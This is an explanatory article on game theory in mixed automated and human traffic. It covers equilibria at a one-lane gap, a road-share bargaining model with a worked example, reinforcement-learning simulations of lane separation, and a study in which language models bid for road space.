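# Static equilibria and learned outcomes in multi-agent driving and bargaining

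## How does a one-shot equilibrium differ from a learned outcome?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. How well a driver fares when merging, overtaking or choosing a route depends partly on what other drivers do at the same moment, so researchers often model road users as players in a game. These players now include automated vehicles (AVs), which operate on public roads among human-driven vehicles (HVs), as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

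An analyst can predict what players will do by writing down the game and finding its equilibria, the outcomes where no player can do better by changing only their own action. The analyst can also let the players adapt through experience, on a real road or in a simulator, and observe how they end up behaving. The two methods do not always give the same answer, and a game with two cars and four outcomes shows why.

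### Two cars at a one-lane gap

Two cars approach a gap from opposite sides, and only one can pass at a time. Each driver, human or software, chooses Go or Yield without seeing the other's choice. This is a one-shot game because each player chooses once and then receives a payoff. Each cell below lists the first car's payoff, then the second car's.

| | Second car goes | Second car yields |
|---|---|---|
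| First car goes | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| First car yields | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If the first car goes and the second yields, the first driver would drop from 3 to 0 by yielding, and the second would drop from 1 to −10 by going, so neither wants to change. The reverse, where the second car goes and the first yields, is an equilibrium for the same reason. The other two cells are not equilibria, because after a crash either driver would rather have yielded, and when both wait either would rather have gone.

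Both of these equilibria are Pareto-efficient, which means that no feasible alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. The yielding driver can get more than 1 only by going first more often, which leaves the other driver with less. Both equilibria give the pair a total of 4, the highest total possible.

Drivers can also randomise. If the other car goes with probability q, going earns −10q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 13q on average, while yielding earns q. A driver will randomise only if the two are equally good, which requires 3 − 13q = q, or q = 3/14. When both drivers go with probability 3/14, neither can gain by changing, so this is the game's mixed equilibrium.

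The mixed equilibrium gives each driver an expected payoff of 3/14, about 0.21. Both cars go in 9 of 196 encounters, or 4.6%, and both wait in about 62%. Even the driver who always yields in a pure equilibrium gets 1, so both drivers do worse in the mixed equilibrium than in either pure one. They could do slightly better by each going with probability 1/7, for an expected payoff of 2/7, but this is not an equilibrium, because a driver whose opponent goes that rarely does better by always going. The mixed equilibrium still deserves attention because it is the only one of the three in which two identical strangers follow the same strategy.

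### Efficiency, total cost and signals

Total cost lets one driver's gain offset another's loss, but Pareto efficiency does not. If a full bus replaces the second car, going first is worth 6 to it instead of 3. Both pure equilibria remain Pareto-efficient, since switching from either one to the other still leaves someone worse off. But the payoffs add up to 7 when the bus goes first and only 4 when the car does, so total cost is lower when the bus goes first. An outcome with the lowest total cost is always Pareto-efficient, but many Pareto-efficient outcomes have a higher total cost.

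The usual measure of the total is the price of anarchy, which Roth (2017) defines in *The Price of Anarchy and Stability* as the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. To apply it to the original two cars, let each driver's cost be the shortfall from the best possible payoff, 3. A clean passage then costs the pair 2, the mixed equilibrium costs 39/7, and the price of anarchy is 39/14, or about 2.8. Among the pure equilibria alone it is 1. The 2.8 figure depends on where one puts zero. If cost is the shortfall from 4 instead, the same game has a price of anarchy of about 1.9. Travel time has a natural zero, so the ratio means more in route choice than it does here.

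A traffic signal removes most of the trouble. Suppose a fair coin decides which car sees Go, and the other car sees Yield. A driver who sees Go knows that the other sees Yield, and earns 3 by obeying against 0 by disobeying. A driver who sees Yield earns 1 by obeying and −10 by disobeying. Both obey, and each averages 2. (Two drivers who met daily could reach the same average by taking turns, but that is repeated play.)

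Independent randomising cannot produce this pattern, since it leaves some chance that both cars go or that neither does. The signal produces it by coordinating the two choices. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint choices such that each player, knowing only their own recommendation, does best to follow it. *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) uses a harsher traffic game, in which a driver gets 1 for going while the other stops, 0 for stopping and −100 for a crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver stops with probability 100/101 and has an expected payoff of 0, while a traffic light gives each driver an average payoff of 1/2.

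At the gap, the signal only averages the two pure equilibria, but correlation achieves more in other games. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, revisit a 1974 example by the game theorist Robert Aumann. The best Nash equilibrium gives each of the two players 14/3, and private, partly shared information raises that to 5. Forges and Ray also review laboratory experiments in which a mediator recommends actions. The vast majority of subjects follow the advice, though the experimenters find it hard to tell why.

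### Three things called "dynamic"

The one-shot game leaves out time, and researchers put time back in three quite different ways, all of which go by the name "dynamic".

An encounter can contain several moves, as when two drivers approach a gap over some seconds and one edges forward while the other brakes. A strategy is then a rule for responding to whatever has happened so far. If the first driver visibly commits before the second has to decide, the second yields, because yielding has a payoff of 1 and going has a payoff of −10. The order of moves therefore determines who goes first. This involves no learning, since two drivers who understood the game perfectly would behave this way on their first meeting.

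Two drivers can also meet repeatedly and remember earlier encounters. A strategy then covers the whole series of meetings, and a driver's choice today may depend on what the other driver did yesterday. Each driver's strategy can still be a plan fixed from the first day, and one can test a pair of such plans for Nash equilibrium just as one tests a pair of single choices.

Learning changes the plan itself. A driver who goes and crashes is less inclined to go next time. The driver's plan on day 100 differs from the plan on day 1 because of the results in between, even if the opponents are different people every time.

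The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A learning rule specifies how to respond to the past, and *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) points out that it can be interpreted as a strategy in a larger dynamic game. Simulated driving also tends to mix the senses, since one training run may consist of thousands of encounters with many moves in each. It still matters which sense a result concerns, because a finding about drivers who remember one another may not hold for drivers who learn from strangers.

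### How reinforcement learning works

Most of the learning vehicles in this literature use reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Psychologists had the idea first, and economists took it up for games in the 1990s. At each step the agent observes a state (its position and speed, say, and those of nearby cars), takes an action and receives a reward. Its aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as it can afterwards. When the action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent corrects the estimate:

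Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between what the agent has just experienced and what it expected, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap it closes. A one-shot game has no next state, so the rule shrinks to the form in Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*:

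Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]

With α = 0.1, a driver at the gap starts with both estimates at 0. The driver goes, the other car yields, and the estimate for Go rises to 0.3. The next time, the driver goes again and crashes, and the estimate falls to −0.73.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value might never discover that another was better, so agents have to explore. Kianercy and Galstyan's agents choose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and the "temperature" T sets the amount of exploration. An agent almost always picks the action it rates highest when T is near zero, and picks nearly at random when T is very high.

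A single Q-learner in a fixed environment with finitely many states will find the best policy, given unlimited time and enough exploration. This guarantee no longer applies when a second driver is also learning, because the environment is no longer fixed. Going at the gap is worth 3 − 13q, where q is the probability that the other driver goes, and q changes as that driver learns. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists this shifting environment among the main difficulties of training several vehicles at once.

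### A property and a process

A Nash equilibrium is a property of a set of strategies, and anyone can verify it from the payoff table without knowing how the players arrived there. A learned outcome is the behaviour that adapting agents show after training or long experience, whether or not it is an equilibrium. It can depend on where the agents started, how they learn, how much they explore, and chance. Predicting traffic from an equilibrium therefore assumes that learning ends at an equilibrium and, if there are several, at the one used for the prediction.

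Learning often does lead to the static equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, argue that Nash equilibrium usually arises from learning or imitation. Commuters, for example, try different routes until no alternative saves time, rather than deducing which routes others will take. In laboratory experiments, subjects' first choices seldom resemble an equilibrium, but in many games their play moves toward one as they gain experience. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, with enough players, one simple adaptive rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. But that fraction is counted over all possible games, and road traffic is not a random draw from them, so the result may not apply to it.

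Learning can lead to an equilibrium at the gap, but there are two pure equilibria, which differ in which car yields. Determining which one occurs is the problem of equilibrium selection. The payoffs are symmetric, so they give no reason to favour either car, and risk dominance, a criterion that favours the safer choice under uncertainty, also ends in a tie. Learning still breaks the tie. In the mixed equilibrium, each car goes 3/14 of the time. If the second car goes slightly less often than that, going becomes the better choice for the first. The first car then goes more often, the second learns to yield more often, and the pair drifts away from the mixed equilibrium until one car always goes.

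*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) describes this result for Chicken, a close relative of the gap game. One naive learner ends up always pushing and the other always giving way, and small differences in their initial parameters decide which is which. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, found the same result in a setting closer to driving. They trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid on conflicting paths, with a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for colliding and a small one for every moment of delay. One agent learned to drive straight across, while the other learned to wait or step aside. Whichever agent happened to find the reward first took the bold role. The paper doesn't include a tally of training runs, so it shows that identical learners can end up in unequal roles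 but not how reliably this happens.

Learning can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium, simply because the learners explore. Kianercy and Galstyan show that with any fixed amount of exploration, their two learners come to rest at points that generally differ from the Nash equilibria. When their equations are applied to the gap game with a temperature of 1, the difference is small, with one car going about 95% of the time and the other almost never. At a temperature of 4, the unequal roles vanish. Each car goes about 37% of the time, both go in nearly 14% of encounters, and each driver averages about −0.43, which is worse than in any of the three equilibria.

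In some more exotic games, play can fail to reach equilibrium even without exploration. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that in a three-action variant of rock-paper-scissors, every deterministic, memoryless adjustment rule has starting points from which play does not end at a Nash equilibrium. The practical importance of this result is unclear. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof requires exact numerical coincidences in the game's payoffs and a demanding definition of convergence. For games without those coincidences, rules that reach equilibrium do exist. The simplest moves straight towards an equilibrium computed beforehand, but this hardly counts as learning, and computing even one step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Nobody has yet found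 an easily computed rule that reaches equilibrium in every game. The known guarantees cover only special classes, including two-player games in which one player has only two actions. The gap example is therefore an easy case, but a busy junction with a dozen vehicles may not be.

Long-run averages of play may be orderly even when play never settles. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* presents a rule under which the frequencies of joint choices converge, with probability one, to the set of correlated equilibria. Drivers who followed this rule could keep changing their behaviour indefinitely, but the record of who went and who yielded would come to look as if a signal had been directing them.

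## Which equilibria are Pareto-efficient when two kinds of vehicle share a road?

At the one-lane gap, both pure equilibria were efficient, and the drivers' interests differed only over who should go first. A wider road can have a pure equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another outcome. *Equilibrium modeling of mixed autonomy traffic flow based on game theory* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2022) treats whole classes of vehicles as the players, such as all the AVs and all the HVs on a stretch of motorway. The two classes compete for the width of the road, and each class's payoff depends only on its own speed. The game has two types of Nash equilibrium, only one of which is always efficient.

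Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Evidence and Quantification of Cooperation of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow*, trace the idea of dividing a road by width to a 1997 model by Daganzo, in which one class of vehicle can use both lanes of a freeway and the other only one. In a 2008 model by Logghe and Immers, trucks use as few lanes as they can without slowing down and leave the rest to cars. That model assumes that trucks cooperate, whereas Li and colleagues ask whether two selfish classes could arrive at a similar arrangement.

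### The rules of the game

Let ρ1 and ρ2 be the densities of the two classes, in vehicles per kilometre of lane, averaged over the whole width of the road. Class i travels at speed u_i(k) when it is alone at density k. This speed falls as density rises, because drivers slow down when they have less room ahead. If class i keeps to a fraction p_i of the width, its density there rises to ρ_i/p_i and its speed is u_i(ρ_i/p_i). For example, a class with 30 vehicles per kilometre that keeps to half the road travels as if its density were 60.

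The two classes bid at the same moment, each for a share between 0 and 1. The payoff to class i is its speed:

- u_i(ρ_i/p_i) if p1 + p2 ≤ 1
- u* if p1 + p2 > 1

When the bids fit on the road, each class drives in its own share. This is the separated state, called the 2-pipe equilibrium in the papers. When the bids don't fit, the classes mix across all lanes and every vehicle moves at the same speed u*. This is the mixed state, or 1-pipe equilibrium. The speed u* depends on the number of vehicles and how closely they follow one another, but not on the bids.

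This formula comes from Chen and colleagues' freeway paper. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2025) uses each class's minimum road share (defined below) instead of its bid, and presents the result as the payoff once the classes have reached an equilibrium. The formula with minimum shares can't serve as the rules of play, because it would no longer matter whether the bids fit, and each class could bid for the whole road and receive the corresponding speed.

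### Which bids are equilibria

The minimum road share p_i* is the share at which a class, driving separately, just matches its speed in the mixed state:

p_i* = ρ_i / u_i⁻¹(u*)

Here u_i⁻¹(u*) is the density at which class i alone would travel at u*. The class travels faster than in mixed traffic if it has more road than p_i*, and slower if it has less.

Suppose class 2 has bid p2. Class 1 can bid 1 − p2, the largest share that still fits, or it can bid more and cause the classes to mix. Fitting in is better if 1 − p2 is larger than p1*, and overbidding is better if it is smaller. Bidding less than 1 − p2 leaves road unused, so class 1 could always do better by asking for more. Class 2 faces the same choice in reverse, and two sets of equilibria result:

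- Separated: p1 + p2 = 1, with p1 ≥ p1* and p2 ≥ p2*.
- Mixed: p1 + p2 > 1, with p1 ≥ 1 − p2* and p2 ≥ 1 − p1*.

In a separated equilibrium, a class that asked for more would end the separation and receive only u*. In a mixed equilibrium, each class has bid so much that the remaining road is worth no more than u* to the other. This condition always holds when both classes bid 1, so the mixed state is always an equilibrium.

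Separated equilibria exist only when the minimum shares p1* and p2* sum to at most 1. The road left over, s = 1 − p1* − p2*, is the cooperation surplus. Class 1 gets p1* + λs and class 2 gets p2* + (1 − λ)s, where the surplus split λ is anywhere from 0 to 1.

If the minimum shares sum to more than 1, every division of the road leaves at least one class slower than u*. The mixed state is then Pareto-efficient, and no other outcome is an equilibrium. If the surplus is positive, any λ strictly between 0 and 1 makes both classes faster than in mixed traffic. (At λ = 0 or λ = 1, one class is faster and the other's speed is unchanged.) The mixed state is then inefficient but still an equilibrium. Every separated equilibrium is efficient, because one class can speed up only by taking road from the other, and mixing makes neither faster. Li, Chen and Zhang call it collective rationality when self-interested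 classes reach one of these efficient separated states.

When the minimum shares sum to exactly 1, both classes drive at u* in the only separated equilibrium. Chen and colleagues classify this borderline case as separated in one passage and as mixed in another, but the speeds are the same either way.

The inefficient equilibrium persists because neither class gains by lowering its bid while the other bids for the whole road, so both have to lower their bids together. A class risks nothing by lowering its bid as long as it still bids at least its minimum share, because it can then never end up slower than u*, whatever the other class does. At the gap, by contrast, a driver who misjudged the other could crash.

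### Where the surplus comes from

A surplus exists only if mixing the two classes wastes road space, which happens when vehicles leave extra room behind the other class. An AV might follow another AV closely, since the two can coordinate, but leave a larger gap behind a human driver. Following distance then depends on the kind of vehicle ahead, which Chen and colleagues call type sensitivity.

The model adjusts a vehicle's spacing according to the class of the vehicle in front, j, using scaling parameters a_j for class 1 vehicles and b_j for class 2 vehicles. At a given speed, a class 2 vehicle behind a class j vehicle takes up 1/b_j times its normal spacing. If b_1 = 0.8, class 2 vehicles leave 25% more room than normal behind class 1 vehicles.

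The mixed speed is the speed at which all the spacings together exactly fill the road. A kilometre of lane holds ρ = ρ1 + ρ2 vehicles. If the two classes are in random order, ρ_iρ_j/ρ of these are class i vehicles travelling behind class j vehicles. Adding up the room they need gives

A · ρ1/u1⁻¹(u*) + B · ρ2/u2⁻¹(u*) = 1

where A = (ρ1/a1 + ρ2/a2)/ρ and B = (ρ1/b1 + ρ2/b2)/ρ. These are the average spacings of the two classes in mixed traffic, relative to normal. The two fractions in the equation are the minimum road shares, so it simplifies to

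A p1* + B p2* = 1

Without type sensitivity, every a_j and b_j is 1, and so are A and B. The minimum shares then sum to exactly 1 and the surplus is zero. This holds however different the two speed functions are, so AVs that simply pack together more tightly than HVs do not create a surplus. If each class's spacing behind its own kind counts as normal (a1 = b2 = 1), rearranging the equation gives

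s = (A − 1) p1* + (B − 1) p2*

The surplus is therefore the road space that the extra spacing takes up in mixed traffic. If both classes follow the other class more closely than their own, s is negative and mixing is the efficient arrangement.

The assumption of random order matters because if the AVs in a mixed lane travelled in long platoons, few of them would be behind a human driver, and much of the waste would disappear without dividing the road by width.

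### A worked example

Let class 1 be HVs with u1(k) = 100 − k, and class 2 be AVs with u2(k) = 100(1 − k/150), with speeds in kilometres per hour and densities in vehicles per kilometre. Both classes drive at 100 on an empty road. HVs stop at a density of 100 and AVs at 150. Each class has a density of 30. HVs leave the same distance behind every vehicle, while AVs leave 25% more room behind an HV than behind another AV, so a1 = a2 = b2 = 1 and b1 = 0.8.

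These numbers give A = 1 and B = (37.5 + 30)/60 = 1.125. Write x for 100 − u*. HVs alone would travel at the mixed speed at density x, and AVs alone at density 1.5x, so the equation becomes

30/x + 1.125 × 30/(1.5x) = 52.5/x = 1

So x = 52.5 and the mixed speed is 47.5. The minimum shares of the road are 30/52.5 = 0.571 for the HVs and 30/78.75 = 0.381 for the AVs, which leaves a surplus of 0.048.

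| Outcome | HV share | AV share | HV speed | AV speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed state | – | – | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Separated, AVs take the whole surplus (λ = 0) | 0.571 | 0.429 | 47.5 | 53.3 |
| Separated, equal split (λ = 0.5) | 0.595 | 0.405 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Separated, equal speeds (λ = 0.6) | 0.600 | 0.400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Separated, HVs take the whole surplus (λ = 1) | 0.619 | 0.381 | 51.5 | 47.5 |

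All five outcomes are equilibria, and all but the first are efficient. With an equal split of the surplus, the AVs gain 3.1 km/h and the HVs gain 2.1 km/h. Equal speeds require giving the HVs 60% of the surplus.

Other divisions of the road are efficient but are not equilibria. If the HVs had 70% of the width, they would drive at 57, and the AVs could not go faster without slowing them. But the AVs would drive at only 33, and they could raise that to 47.5 by overbidding.

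Total travel time in the mixed state is only about 6% higher than under the best division of the road, a price of anarchy of about 1.06. The surplus also depends on the mix of traffic, because it arises only where an AV follows an HV. It falls to 2.4% of the road with 50 HVs and 10 AVs per kilometre, and to 3.1% with 10 HVs and 50 AVs.

### Is type sensitivity strong enough?

In the example, human drivers keep the same distance behind an AV as behind a human driver. Field evidence suggests that they follow AVs more closely, which would remove the surplus. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, a 2026 paper on how drivers cut in ahead of other vehicles, reviews several studies that found this. One study attributed this to drivers exploiting the AV's defensive style.

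Suppose that the HVs leave 20% less room behind an AV than behind another HV (a2 = 1.25), while the AVs still leave 25% more behind an HV. The mixed speed rises to 50.5 and the minimum shares sum to 1.01, so there is no longer a surplus and the mixed state is efficient. Researchers who measured only how AVs follow HVs would have predicted that the mixed state is inefficient.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, estimated that drivers following closely wanted a time gap 11% to 13% longer behind a truck than behind a car. The estimate was uncertain, and including it did not improve predictions. If the AVs in the original example left 12% more room behind HVs instead of 25%, the surplus would halve to 2.3%.

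The simulator study also raises a more basic difficulty for the parameters a_j and b_j, each of which is a single correction for the type of vehicle ahead. Its main finding about trucks was that they changed how often drivers closed up, rather than how drivers followed once they were close. The study therefore recommends modelling the choice of whom to follow and how closely, instead of applying such a correction. But the experiment covered only motorway speeds in one simulator, so it is a reason to measure type sensitivity carefully, not evidence that type sensitivity is absent from ordinary traffic.

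### The road as a Nash demand game

The road-share game has the structure of a much older bargaining model, now called the Nash demand game. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed analysing a negotiation by modelling its steps as a non-cooperative game. In the demand game, two players state their demands at the same time. If both demands can be met, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, each gets their disagreement point. On the road, the demands are bids for width, and the disagreement point is u* for both classes.

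Bargaining theorists have long known that this game has too many equilibria. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) considers two people dividing a pie who both get nothing if their claims together exceed it. A 50–50 split is an equilibrium, but so are 70–30, 80–20 and every division in between. Nash noted that the game generally has "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points" and looked for a way to single one out. His method and later theories of which split the players will choose go beyond the one-shot game.

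Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, observe that every equilibrium of the demand game is Pareto-efficient except the one in which both players demand the most they could get and both end up with their disagreement payoff. They mention this case only in parentheses, but it matters more on a road, where the corresponding outcome is ordinary mixed traffic.

The players can also randomise in equilibrium. In Rasmusen's example, both people sometimes claim 30% of the pie and sometimes 70%. The road has similar equilibria. Suppose each class asks for its minimum share plus either a quarter or three quarters of the surplus. Each is willing to randomise if the other asks for the smaller amount about 35% of the time. Both then ask for the larger amount 42% of the time, and the classes mix. Both ask for the smaller amount 12% of the time, which leaves half the surplus unused.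 Average speeds are 48.6 for the HVs and 49.1 for the AVs. Both classes do better than if they always mixed, but worse than with the equal split.

Unlike in the pie example, the disagreement point can move. If AVs learned to follow human drivers more closely, mixed traffic would speed up, so both classes' disagreement payoffs would rise and there would be less surplus to bargain over.

#### Bids from language models

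In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open language model from 2025, bid for road space, one for the AVs and the other for the HVs. The copies exchanged bids and messages for up to five rounds and reached a deal as soon as their bids summed to at most 1. When both were told to claim as much road as possible, they agreed in 32% of trials. When both were told to be fair, they agreed in 99%, but only 73% of those trials ended in a deal that used more than 80% of the road. In the one-shot game, bids that leave road unused are never an equilibrium, since either side could have asked for more.

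This tested a modified version of the original game. The payoff was the share of road instead of speed, and it fell by 10% for each round of delay. If talks failed, the road was divided in proportion to the two densities, whereas in the original game the classes would have mixed. In the worked example, that rule would give each class half the road, so the AVs would drive at 60 and the HVs at 40, and the AVs would have little reason to settle for less.

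Some of the failures were plain mistakes. In one deadlock, the AV model's final claim was 0.65. The HV model bid second and could have had 0.35 by claiming what was left, but it claimed 0.50 and received 0.22 under the fallback rule. That claim was not a best response, so the breakdown is little evidence of what well-informed selfish players would do.

### What policy can change

Li and colleagues propose a speed policy that guarantees an efficient equilibrium in all traffic conditions. Given the equilibrium conditions, any such policy has to remove the surplus or rule out the excessive bids. Slowing mixed traffic would not be enough, because two bids for the whole road would still be an equilibrium, with a worse outcome.

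In the worked example, the AVs' designers could remove the surplus by having AVs follow HVs as closely as they follow one another. Mixed traffic would then move at 50, the same speed both classes reach when the road is divided 60–40, so there would be nothing left to negotiate. This would reduce the safety margin if the AVs had been leaving extra room because human drivers are less predictable.

Li and colleagues also show that traffic under one lane policy may behave counterintuitively even though every agent is rational. A research-report version of the study, *Design Autonomous Vehicle Behaviors in Heterogeneous Traffic Flow* (2022), adds empirical evidence on the model's assumptions.

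Suppose the road in the worked example has two lanes and the authorities reserve one for AVs. The AVs drive at 60 in their own lane, and none has a reason to leave it. The HVs drive at 40 in the other. Average speed is higher than in the mixed state, but every human driver is slower. In the bargaining game, the HVs would never accept this division because they could overbid and force the classes to mix, but the lane rule removes that option.

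### What the one-shot model leaves open

At least one efficient equilibrium always exists, since either the mixed state is efficient or some separated state is. In the talk *Collective rationality from self-interested agents in mixed autonomy traffic*, Li makes the stronger claim that under mild conditions self-interested agents "can always reach" such equilibria. The one-shot game supports this only in that such equilibria exist. When the surplus is positive, the mixed state is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium will occur or how the surplus will be split.

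The game also doesn't include any process by which traffic could move from one state to the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a one-shot model of whole traffic streams leaves out individual vehicles, car-following and how interactions develop over time. They have since looked for the separated state among simulated AVs that learn, and in recordings of human drivers on a California freeway.

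Real roads are also divided into whole lanes. In the worked example, the HVs' share has to lie between 0.571 and 0.619. A five-lane carriageway with three lanes for HVs and two for AVs would work, but no whole-lane division of two, three or four lanes falls in that range. Chen and colleagues treat road share as a measure of how effectively a class uses the road, which need not match the number of lanes it occupies, so partial separation might still achieve some of the gain. But the model does not show what that separation would look like.

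Another problem is that the equilibrium conditions only rule out gains from changing the bid of a whole class, whereas on a road each driver chooses a lane alone. If the AVs take the whole surplus, they drive at 53.3 km/h and the HVs at 47.5 km/h, so any human driver could go faster by moving into the AVs' part of the road. Even with an equal split, a driver could gain 1 km/h by crossing over. The incentive to cross disappears only when both classes drive at 50 km/h. If drivers are free to change lanes, most of the model's separated equilibria may not last, and the one with equal speeds is the most likely to persist.

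## Do self-interested vehicles that learn reach the efficient equilibrium?

In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen and colleagues look for a process by which traffic could reach the separated state. They put AVs on a simulated road, reward each one mainly for its own speed, and let them learn when to change lanes. The two classes end up partly separated and the road carries more traffic. The study concludes that collective rationality "consistently emerges", though a workshop version, *Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems*, calls the finding "initial evidence". The more cautious description fits better, because the simulations don't establish that the resulting state is an equilibrium or that it is efficient.

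### The simulated road

Chen and colleagues simulate a three-lane ring road, 1,000 metres around, in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator. They use four densities, from about 15 to 43 vehicles per kilometre of lane, or roughly 45 to 130 vehicles on the ring. At each density, AVs make up 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic, for twelve settings in total. They leave out heavy congestion because, in the one-shot model, the mixed state is more likely to be efficient there.

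All vehicles follow the one ahead using a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model. The minimum desired headway is 1.5 seconds for an HV behind any vehicle, 1.25 seconds for an AV behind an HV, and 1 second for an AV behind another AV. This is the same type sensitivity as in the worked road-share example (b1 = 0.8), and it is also an assumption, because the study had no field data on current AVs. AVs can also drive faster, with top speeds drawn at random between 21 and 30 metres per second, compared with 17.5 to 25 for HVs.

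The classes also choose lanes differently. HVs follow LC2013, a fixed rule built into SUMO. AVs use a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of estimates, because there are far too many traffic situations to list. The network receives the AV's position, speed and lane, along with the position, speed, lane and type of each vehicle within 100 metres. It then estimates the value of moving left, moving right or staying put. The reward to AV i at each step is

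R_i = w_speed · u_i − w_change · I_i

where u_i is the AV's own speed and I_i is 1 if it changes lanes and 0 otherwise. The two weights w set how much speed counts relative to lane changes. The reward contains no term for anyone else's speed or for total flow.

All the AVs in a setting share one network, on the assumption that they belong to the same company, so each AV's experience trains them all. Chen and colleagues train a separate network for each setting over 2,000 episodes. The AVs act at random at first, and the share of random actions then falls towards 1%. Rewards level off after about 1,500 episodes. Chen and colleagues then run each trained network ten times, for 1,200 seconds each, with new random starting positions. The baseline is the same traffic with the AVs also following LC2013.

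The ten runs test one trained network in different traffic, so they don't show whether a second network, trained from scratch, would settle into the same arrangement. It might not, because the game has several equilibria.

### How the classes come apart

In the mechanism Chen and colleagues propose, AVs learn to change lanes less often because lane changes are penalized. A lane change disturbs both the lane a vehicle leaves and the lane it enters, so fewer lane changes by AVs make it easier for other vehicles to move. The speed reward also leads AVs to settle in certain lanes and form platoons, in which they can follow one another closely. Under their fixed rule, HVs move away from these occupied lanes. As HVs leave, the AVs' lanes become more uniform, and the AVs have more reason to stay. The classes separate if this feedback reinforces itself and remain mixed otherwise.

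The lane-change counts fit this account. AVs change lanes less often than in the baseline, and HVs more often. Screenshots from one run, with 25 vehicles per kilometre of lane and 75% AVs, show the sequence:

- At 100 seconds, both classes are spread about evenly over the three lanes.
- At 451 seconds, AVs have begun to favour the middle and left lanes, and more HVs are on the right. The AV platoons are still small.
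- At 600 seconds, the platoons are larger, while HVs are still trying different lanes.
- At 1,200 seconds, the classes mostly occupy separate lanes but share the middle one, where the AVs travel together, apart from the HVs.

The one-shot game has no counterpart to this sequence. It also divides a road only by width, whereas in the simulation's final arrangement the classes divide the middle lane lengthwise too, by bunching, which saves space much as a separate lane does.

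However, Chen and colleagues built the first step of the mechanism, the penalty, into the reward. They included it partly because lane changes affect surrounding traffic, so the reward is not purely self-interested, unlike the payoffs in the one-shot game. They report no runs without the penalty and don't show how the outcome varies with its weight. Rahmani and colleagues warn that small changes in reward weights can qualitatively change behaviour when many vehicles learn at once.

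#### The duty to keep right

There is another possible reason for the HVs to gather on the right. Erdmann, in *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO*, describes four motives in the rule that HVs follow. Vehicles change lanes to stay on their route, to help others stay on theirs, to gain speed, and to clear the overtaking lane, as German law requires. On a ring without exits, the first two have little to do. For the keep-right duty, each vehicle carries a running total p, which starts at zero and changes at every step:

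p ← p − tL / (V v T)

Here t is how long the vehicle could expect to drive at its top speed in the lane to its right before having to overtake, L is the speed limit, V is the vehicle's top speed, v is its current speed and T is a constant. The vehicle moves right once p drops below −2. V is in the denominator, so vehicles with lower top speeds move right sooner. All else equal, p falls 1.7 times as fast for a vehicle with a top speed of 17.5 metres per second as for one with a top speed of 30.

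The keep-right duty is active by default, according to SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, and Chen and colleagues don't mention switching it off. In the baseline, it applies to both classes. In the learning runs, the network chooses lanes for the AVs, so only the HVs still have the duty. That alone could leave AVs in the left and middle lanes and HVs on the right, even if the AVs had learned nothing useful. A control run in which AVs followed the ordinary rule without the keep-right duty would show how much of the sorting this explains.

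The duty to clear the overtaking lane also means that the HVs are not entirely selfish. Erdmann notes that one could call this behavior cooperative, since it helps faster vehicles, though the model includes it because the law requires it.

### Measuring the separation

Screenshots show only one run, so Chen and colleagues devised a spatial organization metric for all of them. One part of it measures platooning:

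B = (AVs in platoons − number of platoons) / all AVs

An AV counts as part of a platoon if its spacing is at most the distance it covers in one second plus 1 metre, which is 21 metres at 20 metres per second. Subtracting the number of platoons removes the leaders, which have no AV close ahead. If six of the ten AVs on a road are in platoons, B is 0.5 when they form one platoon and 0.3 when they form three pairs.

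The other part measures how far apart the two classes are. It divides the ring into 30 cells, each one lane wide and 100 metres long. If p_c is the share of all AVs that are in cell c, and q_c is the share of all HVs there, the Hellinger distance between the classes is

H = √( ½ Σ (√p_c − √q_c)² )

H is 0 if both classes have the same distribution over the cells, and 1 if they never share a cell. For example, if each lane is one cell, H is 0.42 when 10% of the AVs are in the right lane and 45% in each of the others, while 60% of the HVs are in the right lane, 30% in the middle and 10% in the left.

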